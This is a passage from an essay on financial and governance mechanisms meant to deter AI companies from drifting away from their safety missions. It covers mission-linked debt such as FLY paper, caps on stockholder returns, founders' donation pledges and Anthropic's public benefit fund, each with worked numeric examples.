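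But carbon emissions are much easier to measure than AI safety. Michaely (2024), in *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance*, found that explicit targets worked for results that companies could measure precisely, such as emissions. For vaguer goals, such as community engagement, less formal schemes also worked, sometimes better. Much of what an AI company means by safety has to be judged, yet Badawi and Bartlett found that executives missed discretionary targets less often than hard ones. An AI company could use explicit targets for security breaches and overdue tests, and have the rest judged by someone who doesn't work for the people being paid.

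### Debt that punishes drift

Instead of changing each employee's award, a company could borrow on terms that make all its stock less valuable if it abandons its mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses two ways to do this.

The first proposal, by the legal scholar Dorothy Lund, is a corporate social responsibility bond. The company borrows money and has to repay it only if it fails to meet agreed social goals.

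The second is FLY ("flexible low-yield") paper, a form of debt that Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean invented and explain in SSIR's *Creative Financing for Social Enterprise*. Lenders accept a low interest rate because they support the company's purpose, and they get no vote. If the owners sell out, lenders can exchange the debt for stock on favourable terms and take much of the gain the owners hoped to keep. The company can pay interest by issuing more FLY paper, which helps if it is growing quickly and short of cash.

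Suppose an AI company is worth $110 billion before subtracting $10 billion of debt, so its stock is worth $100 billion. If it abandoned its mission, it would be worth $130 billion before subtracting debt. Ignoring interest, the value of its stock would then depend on the kind of debt.

| The $10 billion of debt | Value of existing stock if the company keeps its mission | Value if it drifts | Gain from drift |
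|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt | $100 billion | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| Social responsibility bond | $110 billion, since it repays nothing | $120 billion | $10 billion |
| FLY paper that converts into 20 percent of the stock | $100 billion | $104 billion | $4 billion |
| FLY paper that converts into 25 percent of the stock | $100 billion | $97.5 billion | A loss of $2.5 billion |

FLY paper deters drift only if existing holders end up with less than the $100 billion they started with. Their share of the $130 billion must therefore fall below 76.9 percent, so conversion must transfer more than 23 percent of the equity. The social responsibility bond would have to exceed $20 billion to have the same effect, because repaying it must cost more than the company gains by drifting.

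Both instruments affect employees and suppliers through the stock they own. An employee with $10 million of stock would have $12 million after drift financed by ordinary debt, but only $9.75 million if FLY paper converted into a quarter of the company. If Anthropic had issued FLY paper, Amazon and Google would lose in proportion to their stakes. A supplier could still gain overall if drift brought in enough extra sales, since conversion doesn't affect its computing contracts.

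These instruments would probably survive competition for staff better than safety-linked awards, because employees would keep their full share of any profits the company earned while following its mission, and nobody would adjust their individual pay. However, the instruments don't reduce employees' bargaining power. A team that wants to leave for Microsoft can still go, and conversion would only make the stock it leaves behind less valuable.

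The terms also have to anticipate how much the company could gain from drift. If the company would be worth $200 billion with drift and $130 billion without it, FLY paper must convert into more than half the equity to deter drift. AI companies' valuations have changed so fast that a penalty that looked severe when the company borrowed could be trivial two years later. A formula that increased the lenders' share as the company grew would help, but it would frighten ordinary investors.

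### What counts as abandoning the mission

As first designed, FLY paper converts when an owner sells out. Brakman Reiser and Dean acknowledge that gradual mission drift does not cause conversion unless the contract lists other triggers, and that a longer list would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The cases at AI companies show why the list of triggers matters. xAI's decision to give up its benefit corporation status would make an easy trigger because it appears in a state filing. Inflection's founders never sold the company to Microsoft, so a contract that mentioned only sales might not have covered their departure. Anthropic's revision of its promise to pause is a harder case. If a contract had made any weakening of that promise a trigger, the company would have faced the same penalty whether it was acting out of greed or correcting a mistake.

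As with safety-linked pay, someone without a financial interest has to decide whether the company has betrayed its purpose. In the example, $10 billion of debt turns into stock worth $32.5 billion if a quarter of the company changes hands. Lenders would more than triple their money if the company were found to have betrayed its purpose, so they would have a strong reason to claim that it had, and the company's directors would have a strong reason to deny it.

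### Who would buy this debt

Buyers of FLY paper give up a lot of interest. A lender who accepted 3 percent on $10 billion, instead of the 9 percent that Broadcom normally charges Anthropic, would forgo $600 million a year. Buyers of a social responsibility bond give up even more, because they lose all their money if the company behaves well and get a refund if it behaves badly.

Impact Entrepreneur's *Why Impact Finance Innovation Struggles to Scale* identifies philanthropic foundations as possible buyers of FLY paper, but describes it as something lawyers and academics discuss more than investors use. FLY paper has no standard templates or long record, and for a small company the cost of drafting it may "swamp the deal size". An AI developer borrowing $10 billion could easily afford the lawyers, but would have difficulty finding enough people willing to lend at low interest rates to one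 of the most valuable companies in the world.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that private start-ups can't sell such debt to the general public and must rely on wealthy people and institutions, only some of whom would accept lower returns for a social purpose. Anthropic's listing partly removes that obstacle because the company can now raise money from ordinary investors. A charitable investor might reasonably ask why Anthropic needs a subsidy so soon after its share sales. The best argument would be that the money would fund a penalty for drift that shareholders would not otherwise accept. That might persuade a few large foundations to lend, but probably not as much as $10 billion.

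### Paying in cash

Paying employees in cash is the most direct way to stop giving them a share of the profits. Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups seldom have enough cash to do this. A developer with 4,000 employees who each receive $2 million of stock a year would need another $8 billion in cash a year to replace it. A company that can raise tens of billions for computing could raise that much too.

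The company would have to raise much of the money by selling stock to outsiders, so the claim on future profits would move from people who can stop the company from operating to people who mostly can't. This is an advantage at a company like Anthropic, whose voting rules already restrain outside investors. Those investors could still refuse to provide more money, as SoftBank threatened to do at OpenAI.

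Recruitment is a harder problem. If a researcher expects $2 million of stock at a rival to double in value, $2 million in cash is a poor substitute. The company would need to offer more cash, or hire people who prefer certainty and might also be more cautious at work. Employees of a listed company could buy its shares with their salaries, so the company would need to restrict such purchases. People hired before the change would keep the stock they had.

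Cash pay also has the drawback of strengthening employees' bargaining power, because they would have no unvested stock to lose by resigning. They would have less reason to demand a reckless launch, but their threats to leave over anything they did care about would be more believable.

Paying suppliers in cash instead of stock would only partly remove their financial interest in an AI company's growth. A cloud provider without stock would no longer gain from a higher share price, but it would still want the company to grow and buy more computing.

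### Capping what employees and suppliers can earn

A company could instead keep paying in stock but limit how much each holder can receive, as OpenAI did, very loosely, until October 2025. Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that caps reliably make stockholders more careful and gives an example in which a cap makes them less careful.

A start-up called Alpha is worth $100 million and has two equal owners. Juliette's profits are uncapped, while Romeo must give any profits above a cap to a nonprofit. Alpha is considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits or lower it to $90 million because of development costs. On average Alpha gains $5 million, so Juliette gains $2.5 million and approves. Whether Romeo approves depends on his cap.

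| Romeo's cap | His payout if the feature loses money | His payout if it makes money | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | A loss of $2.5 million |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | A gain of $2.5 million |

The highest cap has no effect. With the middle cap, Romeo would bear his share of any loss but receive none of the gain, so he has a financial reason to oppose a feature that is good for both the company and the public. With the lowest cap, he has no financial stake in the decision, and even a weak conscience would lead him to approve the feature.

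The example is correct, but the same cap would also discourage dangerous projects. If Alpha were considering a reckless early launch with the same odds and payouts, the middle cap would make Romeo oppose it while Juliette approved. A cap near the expected payout discourages all financial gambles, and the superstakeholder argument is mainly a worry that employees with stock like gambles too much. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often safety measures are themselves gambles. Weiss accepts that a cap low enough to have an effect helps when profit and the public interest conflict.

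A cap on returns restrains an investor less when the investor is also a supplier. Capping Amazon's return on Anthropic stock, for example, would not limit what Amazon earns by selling computing to Anthropic. Weiss cites figures showing that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate investment arms, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology or demand for their own products. The same problem can arise with individuals. Weiss notes reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Sam Altman held an interest.

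A low cap would also be hard to maintain while rivals offered unlimited stock. Employees who had reached the cap would gain no more from the company's growth and could start again elsewhere, so caps may increase departures. Weiss thinks that only start-ups with exceptional appeal can impose such terms, and that even their position weakens as they need more capital. OpenAI's decision to abandon its caps fits that prediction.

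Weiss criticises these structures more than he designs replacements. He argues that an ordinary corporation can achieve much of what they promise through contracts, for example by giving a safety-minded shareholder a veto over certain decisions. He also sensibly urges policymakers to look at who controls a start-up's money, computing and expertise, whatever its charter says. But a contractual veto would not change employees' motives or their ability to leave, and neither did the stronger powers that OpenAI's directors had in 2023.

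### Founders' pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their stock in the company. At the offer price of $83, a founder with 240 million shares holds about $19.9 billion and would keep about $4 billion. If an early release raised the share price by 40 percent, the founder would personally gain $1.6 billion, instead of $8 billion without the pledge.

A pledge removes most of a founder's selfish reason to pursue profit, but most people would still find $1.6 billion motivating. The other $6.4 billion would go to causes the founder had chosen, so someone who cared deeply about those causes might want the higher price just as much as before. A founder who plans to donate in 20 years also has time to change their mind unless the pledge is legally binding.

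Founders' pledges to give up their own money do not change their voting power. The pledges remain workable when companies compete for staff, because nobody else's pay changes. For the same reason, they do not change most employees' motives.

Some other stockholders have apparently made pledges too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that earlier pledges and a planned public benefit fund would commit about 20 percent of its shares. The founders' pledges account for roughly 8 percent and the fund for 5, which leaves about 7 percent from other people, presumably including employees. Voluntary pledges don't deter recruits, but the people most likely to make them already care least about the money.

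### Anthropic's public benefit fund

Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. According to Lichtenberg, the fund holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. The fund cannot use the stock for lobbying or political donations.

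The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. Anthropic chose this form for flexibility. Three days after the announcement, it had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

The fund shares out profits but does not give employees or suppliers a reason to want less profit. The board may add 2 percent of the shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. The first addition would raise the fund's stake from 5 to 7 percent of a company worth 50 percent more, so the stake would more than double in value. Employees who wanted the public to benefit would have an extra reason to favour growth, including growth from a launch they considered risky. Other stockholders would still keep nearly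 all their gains, since the extra 2 percent for the fund would reduce a 50 percent gain to about 47 percent.

The fund does not change anyone's bargaining power, and it costs recruits too little to deter them. It may do a great deal of good with $70 billion, but it spends the proceeds of the company's success and does not address mission risk, which concerns how the company achieves that success.

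Such a fund would serve that purpose better with a different trigger. Anthropic could promise to issue stock to an independent charity if it abandoned specified commitments, and pay nothing extra for growth. This would work like FLY paper without needing anyone to lend money cheaply. If drift would raise a debt-free company's value from $110 billion to $130 billion, the charity would have to receive more than 15.4 percent of the stock to make drift unprofitable for the other shareholders. Giving the charity 5 percent would deter only drift that raised the company's value by less than about 5.3 percent.

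The charity would have to be separate from the company, because stock that a company issues to its own subsidiary costs other shareholders nothing until the subsidiary sells it or gives it away. The charity also should not decide whether the company had drifted from its mission, because it would receive the stock if the company had.
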